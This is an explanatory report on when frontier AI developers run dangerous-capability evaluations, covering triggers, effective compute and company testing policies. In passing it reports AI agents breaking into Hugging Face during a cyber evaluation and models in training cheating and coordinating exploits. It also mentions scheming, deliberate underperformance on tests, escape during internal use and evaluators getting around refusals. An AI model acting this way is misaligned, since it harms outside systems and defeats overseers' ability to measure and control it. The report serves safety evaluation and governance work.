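# When to run dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models, and what should wait for their results

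## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and where they fall in a model's life

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own. Developers, outside organisations and government institutes run these tests on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can do. The results inform decisions about whether to keep training a model, how closely to guard it and whom to let use it.

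Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do, whatever it does by default. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them from alignment evaluations, which look for a propensity to cause harm. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice to cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This assumption is severe because a model that refuses harmful requests today may stop refusing once a user finds the right wording, or once someone steals a copy and trains the refusals away.

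*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a model's skill as dangerous when it weakens an obstacle between a particular actor and a specified harm. An impressive skill may not meet that test. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment well, but the actor would still need centrifuges. CSIS cites biology results that show a similar gap. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

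### From a threat to a safeguard

A practice network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates how an evaluation result informs a decision. The process starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. In this case, an attacker who already has access to part of a small company's network directs an AI model to take over the rest.

Evaluators choose tasks to fit the threat model. AISI had long used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a computer system to find a hidden string, but these test single skills, and a real attack chains dozens of steps together. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI therefore used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Getting from first reconnaissance to full control of the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

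The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. The methods in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* include better prompts, extra training on similar tasks, ways around the model's refusals, and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act repeatedly. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. On the practice network, performance depended heavily on the budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. Evaluators can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks that they score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

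Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to do so, and the next best model averaged 16 steps.

Whether 3 in 10 is a lot depends on the capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards or a halt are required. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer had set the threshold at 5 completed attacks in 10 attempts, and had promised to withhold any model that reached it from outside customers until the developer's monitoring could stop such attacks. Mythos Preview would have been released because it scored below the threshold. That could have been a mistake, because ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that truly succeeds half the time will complete three or fewer attacks in ten attempts about 17% of the time.

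Real thresholds are harder to express as a number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Even a perfect record on the practice network would not show whether a model can do either, because the network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them.

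OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI then placed Astra at the Critical level, which under its framework calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

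### The stages of a model's life

At the planning stage the model doesn't exist yet, but developers can test its predecessors and small experimental models, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, and extrapolate from the results. For the practice network, they would plot steps completed against the amount of training and extend the trend to get a forecast. The forecast may be wrong, because some abilities appear only at larger scale.

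Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large body of data. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggests fixing some of these test points in advance, so that results can inform a decision to pause or adjust the training. But a checkpoint from pre-training tends to continue the text it is given instead of following instructions. It would probably do badly on the practice network without further training, and its low score would be weak evidence of what the same model could do after that training.

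That further training, called post-training, turns the raw model into one that follows instructions, uses tools and refuses harmful requests. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The practice network becomes a fair test at this stage, though the result can change between checkpoints. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. Under the invented rule of five in ten, the model would have passed at one checkpoint and failed at a later one. Chance may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the newer checkpoint also completed a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had completed.

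The difference also confused outsiders. Some claimed that Mythos Preview was no better than a rival, GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group, traced those claims to tests of an early internal checkpoint, which was much weaker than the version the developer had given its chosen partners.

Post-training raises two further difficulties. First, tests run only at the end may reveal little about the underlying model, as Shevlane and colleagues warned, because safety training can hide abilities without removing them. Second, a model in reinforcement learning is already acting, sometimes with real tools, so a test at the end of post-training comes too late to address the risks of those actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. According to a timeline relayed by CSIS, models still in training had mistakenly been given impossible tasks weeks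 earlier, and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. In August, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring Astra for risky actions during training and evaluation too.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release, typically as an assistant to its programmers and researchers. Shevlane and colleagues thought that even this could require testing beforehand, for instance of whether the model can slip subtle vulnerabilities into code. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its safety policy, counted both theft and escape during internal use among the risks of merely possessing a powerful model. The practice network's threat model assumes an attacker with a foothold in a company network, and a coding assistant used inside the developer has one from the first day. Evaluators can measure whether the model could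 exploit that position, but they largely have to watch it in use to learn how it behaves over weeks of real work with real passwords within reach.

In a limited release, the developer gives selected outsiders access to the model or its riskiest abilities. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before extending them to more defenders. By this stage, the developer also needs to test the safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into giving disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, selected customers don't represent criminals well, so a limited release without incidents is weak evidence that an open release would be safe.

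OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Once a model is public, anyone can try to elicit its capabilities. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, according to Shevlane and colleagues. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot take them back, and users may remove the safeguards.

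The model can also gain abilities after launch without the developer changing its weights. Web search, a longer context window, or a service that lets customers train the model further may each add some. AISI treats such updates as reasons to test again, along with outside developments such as a better scaffold published by someone else. A launch-day score on the practice network therefore applies only to the tools and token budget available at the time.

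### Who runs the tests, and what they need

The developer's own team knows most about the model and has the deepest access to it, and Shevlane and colleagues see no substitute for its work. The team mostly needs organisational support, including checkpoints as training produces them and enough computing time to test them properly. Shevlane and colleagues also suggest a safety evaluation group that is separate from the people who build the model and reports directly to the company's leaders. They advise developers against promising customers or investors a firm release date, since that leaves no room to delay the release if the results are bad.

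Independent organisations have fewer ties to the outcome and much less access. METR, a research non-profit, tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to spread on their own before the models' wider release, when it still went by the name ARC Evals. Apollo Research, another independent group, is known for its tests of deceptive behaviour. The UK government's 2023 document sets out what such evaluators need from a developer:

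- enough time, and more of it as models become riskier or more complex
- a secure way to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further
- versions of the model without safety mitigations
- related models of different sizes, so that they can study trends
- the filters and other components of the deployed system
- freedom to share their results, within limits.

Without access to a version of the model that has no safeguards, evaluators can't tell whether a low score on the practice network means that the model could not attack it or that it declined to. Evaluators also need enough time. In 2024, AISI expected light automated tests to take a few days and the deepest tests, which may involve expert attackers and trials with human volunteers, to take several weeks.

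Government institutes need the same things from a developer, along with arrangements for secret work, because they can use classified knowledge of threats to design tests. AISI has been building its evaluation team since November 2023. Its American counterpart also dates from 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements, and developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

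Public ownership does not guarantee independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, by then called CAISSI, as reporting informally to a White House office. The institutes also do not certify models as safe, which AISI considers the science too young to support.

### Where the practice came from

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed building evaluation results into decisions about training, deployment and security. Earlier tests had mostly dealt with matters such as bias and truthfulness. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed that September. It described a scheme under which a developer states which abilities its current protections can handle and stops scaling up when a model exceeds them. METR hoped the idea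 would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt only if tests found abilities the protections couldn't handle. It conceded that nobody yet knew how to build tests that reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

Anthropic had adopted the first company policy of this kind a week earlier, drawing on METR's work. Its safety levels were modelled loosely on those for biological laboratories. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, commits them to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

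Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, nine addressed how often to evaluate, and seven covered elicitation. The Seoul text calls for risk assessment before deployment without qualification, but before and during training only "as appropriate". That leaves open what should trigger a test, which steps must wait for the result, and who controls the access, computing power and time that testing requires.

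## Dates, milestones and events as triggers for an evaluation

A trigger is the condition that makes an evaluation due. It may be a calendar date, the end of a training phase, or the discovery of a better way to draw out a model's abilities. The choice of trigger matters because a developer can keep its promise to test but do so at the wrong time, such as a month before the training that makes the model good at hacking, or a month after employees began relying on the model.

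### Six kinds of trigger

A calendar trigger makes a test due after a fixed time, whether or not the model has changed. For example, the South Korean internet company Naver aims to run a test every quarter, according to METR's comparison of company policies.

A trigger can instead be a milestone, which depends on the state of the project rather than the date. The milestone can be an amount of training, which developers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs. It can also be a stage of development, such as the end of pre-training or the first day employees use the model for real work.

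With an early-warning trigger, the developer runs a cheap automated test often, and the full evaluation is due once the score is high enough. A change in the model's use or tools can also trigger an evaluation, for instance when the developer gives an existing model a web browser or lets customers train it further. So can an event outside the company, such as the publication of a new elicitation method.

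These triggers differ in who can see them and in how easily someone could get around them.

| Trigger | Who can observe it | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Anyone, if the developer publishes dated results | Rush the test, or test a convenient model on the day |
| Amount of training | The developer, and perhaps its cloud provider | Split the training into several runs, or leave some of it out of the count |
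| Stage of development | The developer's staff | Describe a new training phase as an update, or everyday internal use as research |
| Early-warning score | Whoever runs the screening test | Elicit weakly, or choose a test on which scores barely move |
| Change of use or tools | The public for launched products, only the developer for internal ones | Call the change minor, or make it in small steps |
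| Outside event | Anyone who follows the field | Judge the event irrelevant |

The triggers that track a model's abilities most closely are mostly visible only to the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to an extra risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. If Anthropic is slow to make that determination, the analysis will be late, and nobody outside the company could tell.

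### The argument for milestones

The case for tying evaluations to milestones rests on the premise that risk depends on capability, which changes as development progresses. Because development is uneven and schedules slip, an evaluation on a fixed date will tend to come too early or too late.

The first premise is only partly true, because risk also depends on who has access to the model. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, recommends that developers test during training for the risk that someone steals the weights, and before internal deployment for the risk of scheming, in which a model fakes good behaviour to gain power. It says tests for misuse can wait until just before external deployment.

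The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes a similar distinction in its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Attackers with few resources usually need a widely released model, so developers can test for that kind of misuse close to launch. But a model that acts autonomously, deceives its testers or would be valuable to a sophisticated thief can be dangerous while it is still in training.

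Risk depends on both a model's capability and the access people have to it. Access also changes at identifiable steps, so milestones can still serve as triggers, but an amount of training cannot be the only milestone. A model whose training ended in May becomes riskier in June if the company opens it to the public.

The second premise holds for a model's weights, which don't change in storage, but it holds less well for what people can get out of them, because techniques keep improving. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which METR quotes, required a comprehensive test once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure them directly.

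Recent events support the third premise, because a testing calendar drawn up in January would not have accounted for any of them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was holding back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones. By November it had held back a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

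Capability rises more evenly at some developers than at others. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers who raise it in small, planned steps meet fewer surprises, and a test scheduled by date would suit them better.

Suppose a company tests its models on the first day of each quarter. A model finishes training on 20 January, and employees start using it on 25 January. The January test is too early because training has not finished, and its result may reveal little if the model has not yet been fine-tuned. By the April test, employees have been using the model for more than nine weeks.

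However, late tests result as much from the length of the interval as from the use of a calendar. A weekly test could never be more than a week late. The AI Lab Watch post treats frequent testing as a substitute for a large safety buffer, the gap between the capability level that raises the alarm and the level that is dangerous. Using dates to track fast development therefore requires a lot of testing, which developers can manage with automated tests that finish in days, but hardly with trials that use human volunteers.

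### Gains after training

The most serious objection to milestones is that a finished model can gain abilities without passing any training milestone. METR counts new tools, better scaffolding and more computing power spent on each answer among the sources of such gains.

Better elicitation can raise test scores substantially. Meta had published a set of cyber tests without any effort at elicitation. Google's Project Naptime then applied basic techniques to those tests and raised performance on one class of them from 5% to 100%, according to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*. This is an extreme case. Because the starting point was no elicitation, the result is better evidence of how badly a careless test can underestimate a model than of how quickly techniques improve.

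AISI's 2026 tests on its practice network are better evidence about a model that evaluators had already worked hard on. Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when its token budget ran out, so someone with a larger budget could probably have got better results from the same weights.

OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". It therefore wanted automated evaluations that it could run more frequently. Its framework also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

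A defender of milestones can reply that most of these gains come with an event of their own. The developer can test again when it adds a browser, opens fine-tuning to customers, or sees a striking new technique published. But fifty small improvements to public agent software might together make a model much more capable, even if none of them alone would prompt a new test. Developers can catch such gradual gains by also setting a maximum interval between tests.

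The problem is hardest when a developer publishes the weights. A reader of the AI Lab Watch post pointed out that outsiders may later apply new methods of reasoning training to an open model, in which case tests at release would significantly underestimate what people could build from it. Retesting at a maximum interval would still reveal the gain, but too late for the developer to withdraw the weights. The developer therefore has to allow for future methods before release, either by applying the best available training to the model it tests or by leaving a larger safety buffer.

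### What outsiders can check, and what evaluators must book

Another objection to private milestones is that outsiders cannot check them as they can check a date. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Nobody could count how many days late a developer was under a rule that required testing "when the model is notably more capable".

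Yet outsiders learned of the delay only because Anthropic reported it, and the company said that its old policy had defined the interval ambiguously. A policy that sets a deadline needs to specify when the interval starts and whether the test must begin or end by the deadline. Anthropic also said that the extra days had improved its elicitation, which suggests that testing on time can make the results worse. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

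Outsiders can check a private milestone if the developer gives them access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code and training data among the materials OpenAI offered. METR's two assessments were to focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An assessor with that access could see when a run reached a given amount of training and whether a test followed, although METR's assignment concerned alignment and monitoring, not the timing of capability tests.

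The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo's team of six was to work inside the company for four months. Evaluators embedded this way might verify milestones that fall within those months, but someone has to check compliance with a rule about milestones for as long as the rule applies.

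The last, practical objection is that evaluators have to book staff, experts and laboratories for particular dates, and a milestone may move. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Tests of whether a model can remove a specific obstacle for an attacker take from a few days to a couple of weeks once evaluators have the model. Large attack simulations, in which novices work with and without a model's help, need so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

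The Forum suggests detaching slow studies from individual releases. Developers would run human trials periodically to gauge the risk from models of a given level, then apply the findings to similar models. Quick automated tests would stay tied to each model's milestones. This makes the trials much easier to schedule, but their results become outdated as models improve. For instance, the laboratory trial that CSIS cites cannot show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would enable people to do.

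### Leading indicators

A developer with many training runs cannot give each one a full evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence for finding the runs that need one.

The developer first screens its planned models. It may exempt those that use less than a set amount of computation from the assessment. Specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, are not exempt, because a small one could be dangerous while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. For models above the threshold, staff consider whether the model is a planned flagship, uses significantly better algorithms, or handles new kinds of input.

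During training, the team watches leading indicators, which are easy-to-run measurements that may show a jump in ability early. These include benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. The team compares the results with the pattern from earlier generations. The model continues on the standard schedule unless its ability jumps in a risky area, which the team should investigate immediately. If further tests confirm the jump, the developer may strengthen security for the rest of training and restrict access before employees start using the model.

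An unexpectedly low score can also justify more testing, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

The method depends on the link between benchmark gains and real-world ability, which the Forum admits is weak because nobody can yet reliably predict one from the other. A benchmark also stops giving warning once models score near the top of it. The Forum's report is not binding. It describes what developers "may" do and notes that live dashboards of these indicators were not yet established practice in 2025.

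OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of an early warning. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements but continued testing. By 1 September, OpenAI had run further evaluations and placed the model at the Critical level.

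OpenAI acted on the warning 25 days before it announced a final judgement. It was right to act first, because waiting for certainty would have left the model in less secure environments while the company suspected a problem. But "cannot rule out" is a judgement rather than a score, so an outsider cannot tell whether the warning came at the first sign of danger or some weeks later.

### Testing more often as a run proceeds

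A leading indicator helps only if the developer checks it often enough. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed testing more often as a training run grows.

Under his scheme, a company with a better algorithm or dataset would first train a small version of the model, using far less computation than the last frontier model used, then pause and test it. If the small model already beats the old frontier model, a large jump is coming and the company can stop. During a full run, software would test the model automatically at intervals that shorten exponentially after 10²² FLOP. It would halt training if scores jumped suddenly, or if early results suggested that the model would go far beyond the frontier.

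The best reason for such a schedule is that missing a dangerous capability matters more as the run goes on. While a new model is much weaker than the last frontier model, developers already know roughly what models of its strength can do. Once it passes the frontier, no earlier evaluation covers models that strong. Hillebrandt adds that some abilities emerge late in training.

Improvement tends to depend on the ratio by which computation grows, so it would be wrong to assume that ability grows faster towards the end of a training run. In a run of 10²³ FLOP with a test every 10²² FLOP, computation doubles between the first test and the second but grows by only 11% between the ninth and the tenth. Evenly spaced tests therefore already cover smaller proportional increases in computation as the run proceeds, and the case for shortening the intervals further has to rest on the stakes.

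Another difficulty with the automatic stop is that some tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, so a model that improves smoothly can appear to leap from failure to success. Hillebrandt recognised this problem and proposed a statistical check, with a significance level fixed in advance, to limit false alarms from repeated testing. This check can show that a jump in the score is not due to chance, but not that the underlying ability changed suddenly.

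None of the policy passages that METR quotes contains an accelerating schedule. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 resembled the first part of Hillebrandt's proposal when it put its largest reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at smaller scale. But OpenAI wanted evidence that the models behaved as intended and that its safeguards worked, whereas Hillebrandt wanted to forecast ability.

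### What company policies require

The nine company policies in METR's comparison that address when to evaluate typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The companies differ a good deal in what triggers a particular test.

Releases and changes are the main triggers for evaluation at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Amazon. Google DeepMind assesses risk for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities. It says the end of a pre-training or post-training run "may" also trigger capability tests. OpenAI's evaluations cover every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, major internal agents, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Amazon tests during training, before deployment and before major updates.

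Meta, G42 and Magic rely on screening scores. Meta tests a first checkpoint and does further testing if the model performs well enough. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores worse on relevant benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitively below it. This saves work, but G42 then inherits any mistake in the other organisation's evaluation. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, uses 50% accuracy on a public coding benchmark as the signal to build a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations. If those evaluations are not ready when a model exceeds 50%, Magic promises to halt further development until they are. But because Magic checks the score at the end of a training run, a large run could take the model well past 50% before the company finds out.

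In the passages that METR quotes, only Anthropic, Microsoft and Naver combined a trigger based on a model's development with a maximum time between evaluations. Microsoft, the clearest example, screens a model during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

There is a stronger argument for combining milestones with a maximum interval, though only three of the nine policies do so. Milestone evaluations can catch a sudden advance between two scheduled dates. The maximum interval covers gradual gains and milestones that never arrive, and outsiders can check whether the developer has kept to it. The EU's Code of Practice, a guide to the duties of AI developers under European law, mentions time, training compute and stages of development as possible triggers, but doesn't require developers to combine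 them.

Anthropic now uses the combination of a schedule and a capability trigger for reports instead of tests. In its 2026 policy, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those already covered. Outsiders can check when a report was published, but they cannot infer from the date that Anthropic ran new capability tests at any particular time. Anthropic also has 30 days to analyse an internal model, which leaves time for the model to be used a good deal before outsiders learn of the risk.

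### Three hard cases

Suppose a company plans to finish pre-training a model in March and test it then, but the project slips to September. A test fixed for March would examine an unfinished checkpoint. A rule based only on the milestone would allow six months without any test, even if staff kept improving other models. The company should move the milestone test to September and test its most capable existing model at least as often as the maximum interval requires.

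The delay may also make the milestone out of date. Hillebrandt used an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every nine months. At that rate, a run that starts six months late and uses the newest methods gets about 1.6 times as much from the same computation. A test scheduled for a certain number of FLOP would then take place when the model is more capable than the company had intended. The company should recalculate the milestone before it restarts.

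In another case, the weights stay the same but the developer adds a tool that lets the model run code on remote computers. A rule based on training would not require an evaluation. OpenAI's framework would cover the change if it were significant enough that the existing reports no longer reasonably applied, but the developer decides whether it is and has a commercial reason to say no. A better rule would require a quick test with and without the tool, and a full evaluation if the scores differ much. The developer could limit that evaluation to the relevant dangers, since a code-running tool calls for new cyber tests but gives little reason to repeat a laboratory trial in biology.

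The quick test does not help when customers connect their own tools. The developer may not know what the customers have built and has no launch date to use as a trigger, so it has to rely on monitoring, outside reports and the maximum interval.

The third company never formally finishes training. It continues reinforcement learning indefinitely and releases a new snapshot every few weeks, so a rule to test at the end of post-training would never require a test. A rule to test after a significant improvement could also fail if the company compares each snapshot only with the previous one. Ten successive gains of 8% more than double a score, though each might look too small to count as significant.

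Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this problem by comparing a model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so small gains add up until a test is due. The company in this example could also count training from the last full test, and treat the first use of any snapshot outside the training environment as a separate stage. OpenAI now similarly separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. But a model that stays in training can still take harmful actions there, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If a run has no end, the company therefore also needs to test after set amounts of training, and to set a maximum time between tests in case it miscounts.

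## Effective compute and the testing intervals companies have set

A company that promises to test after a set amount of training needs a way to measure training. It could count calculations, but a developer with better methods gets a more capable model from the same number of them. Effective compute adjusts for this. It is the physical computation used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the methods are:

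effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic-efficiency factor

The factor compares the new method with a reference method, usually the one used to train an earlier model. If the new method needs a third of the computation to reach the same performance, the factor is 3, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a testing interval as a multiple of effective compute. Their later policies include none of those multiples.

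### How a developer estimates it

The physical part of effective compute is fairly easy to estimate. Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can check this estimate against its records of how many chips ran and for how long.

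To estimate the efficiency factor, a developer trains a series of small models with the old method, each with more computation than the last, and records their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The losses fall along a fairly smooth curve, which the developer extends to larger amounts of computation. It then trains a model with the new method and finds the point on the old curve with the same loss. If the old method would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the model above, the factor is 3.

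The curve is shallow, so small errors in loss cause large errors in the compute estimate. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A fourfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by only about 7%, and a 1% error in the loss shifts the compute estimate by 22%. The developer also has to extend the old curve to sizes at which it never used the old method, so it can't check the most important part of the curve.

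A single factor can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose better programming data makes a model as good at coding as a model trained on the old data with eight times the compute, but only as good at biology as one with 1.5 times. If physical compute has not changed, a fourfold rule requires a test if the developer measures coding but not if it measures biology. Anthropic's October 2024 policy dealt with this by applying its fourfold rule to automated tests in the areas where it saw risk.

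Outsiders can sometimes estimate the physical compute from reports about a company's chips and the length of a run. They cannot estimate the factor this way, because they would need the old method's curve, the new method and the text used to measure loss, all of which companies keep secret. They can estimate it from a released model's benchmark scores, but by then any test due during training should already have been run. An assessor working inside the company could check the calculation if the company had fixed the reference method in advance. Otherwise, the company could choose the reference method that gave the more convenient answer.

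### The rules, version by version

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The fourfold step was smaller than the sixfold safety buffer the tests were supposed to leave, although Anthropic later admitted that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

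The October 2024 version kept the fourfold rule and lengthened the time interval to six months. A comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the same two conditions for the May 2025 version, 2.2.

Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether either condition held, and to run the full test if so, but the rule didn't specify how often to check. In an online discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic argued that promising to run the full test at least every six months would be better. If staff checked every two months, for instance, the full test might begin almost eight months after the previous one. In the same discussion, a member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team conceded that earlier tests had significantly under-elicited the models, but said that the models were far enough below the thresholds for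 it not to matter. That is some support for Anthropic's decision to allow more time between tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the smallest multiple, calling for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Its replacement, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ties evaluation to release instead. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment, and an internal safety group reviews the results and may recommend deeper tests. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal requirements.

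Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had the largest multiple. The company was "aiming" to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has no fixed number, and the company instead adjusts the frequency of its early-warning tests to the pace of progress. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for one kind of cyber ability, Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. Shortening the interval after a worrying result makes sense, but outsiders can't tell what the interval was before or after.

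Anthropic removed its own multiple in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, which also ended its promise to pause unilaterally. However, the company paused general releases of new advanced models that November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective from July 2026, the Risk Reports due every three to six months must describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The reports cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, including any that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must describe each model's capability evaluations and give the results.

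| Company | Original rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or three months (2023); six months from 2024 | Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a "significantly more capable" public model (2026) |
| OpenAI | Twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Tests before deployment of each covered model (2025) |
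| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular early-warning tests, more frequent as progress speeds up (2025) |

The only number left in Anthropic's policy is therefore a deadline for reports. The company has kept to the new format, at least in publishing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The earlier fourfold rule could not prevent such a change, but it limited how much scaling could happen between two tests.

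*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. It also argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. This is a reasonable defence of dropping a number that nobody could measure well. Employees lost more from the change than outsiders, who could never check the multiple. Under the old rule, an engineer who calculated a ratio of 4.3 could tell a manager that a test was due, whereas "significantly more capable" gives the engineer no threshold to cite.

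### From multiples to months

A multiple is easier to judge once it is converted into time. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by a factor of Gᵗ in t years. Setting Gᵗ equal to the multiple r and solving for t gives:

t = ln(r) / ln(G)

The difficulty is choosing G. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows roughly 15-fold a year.

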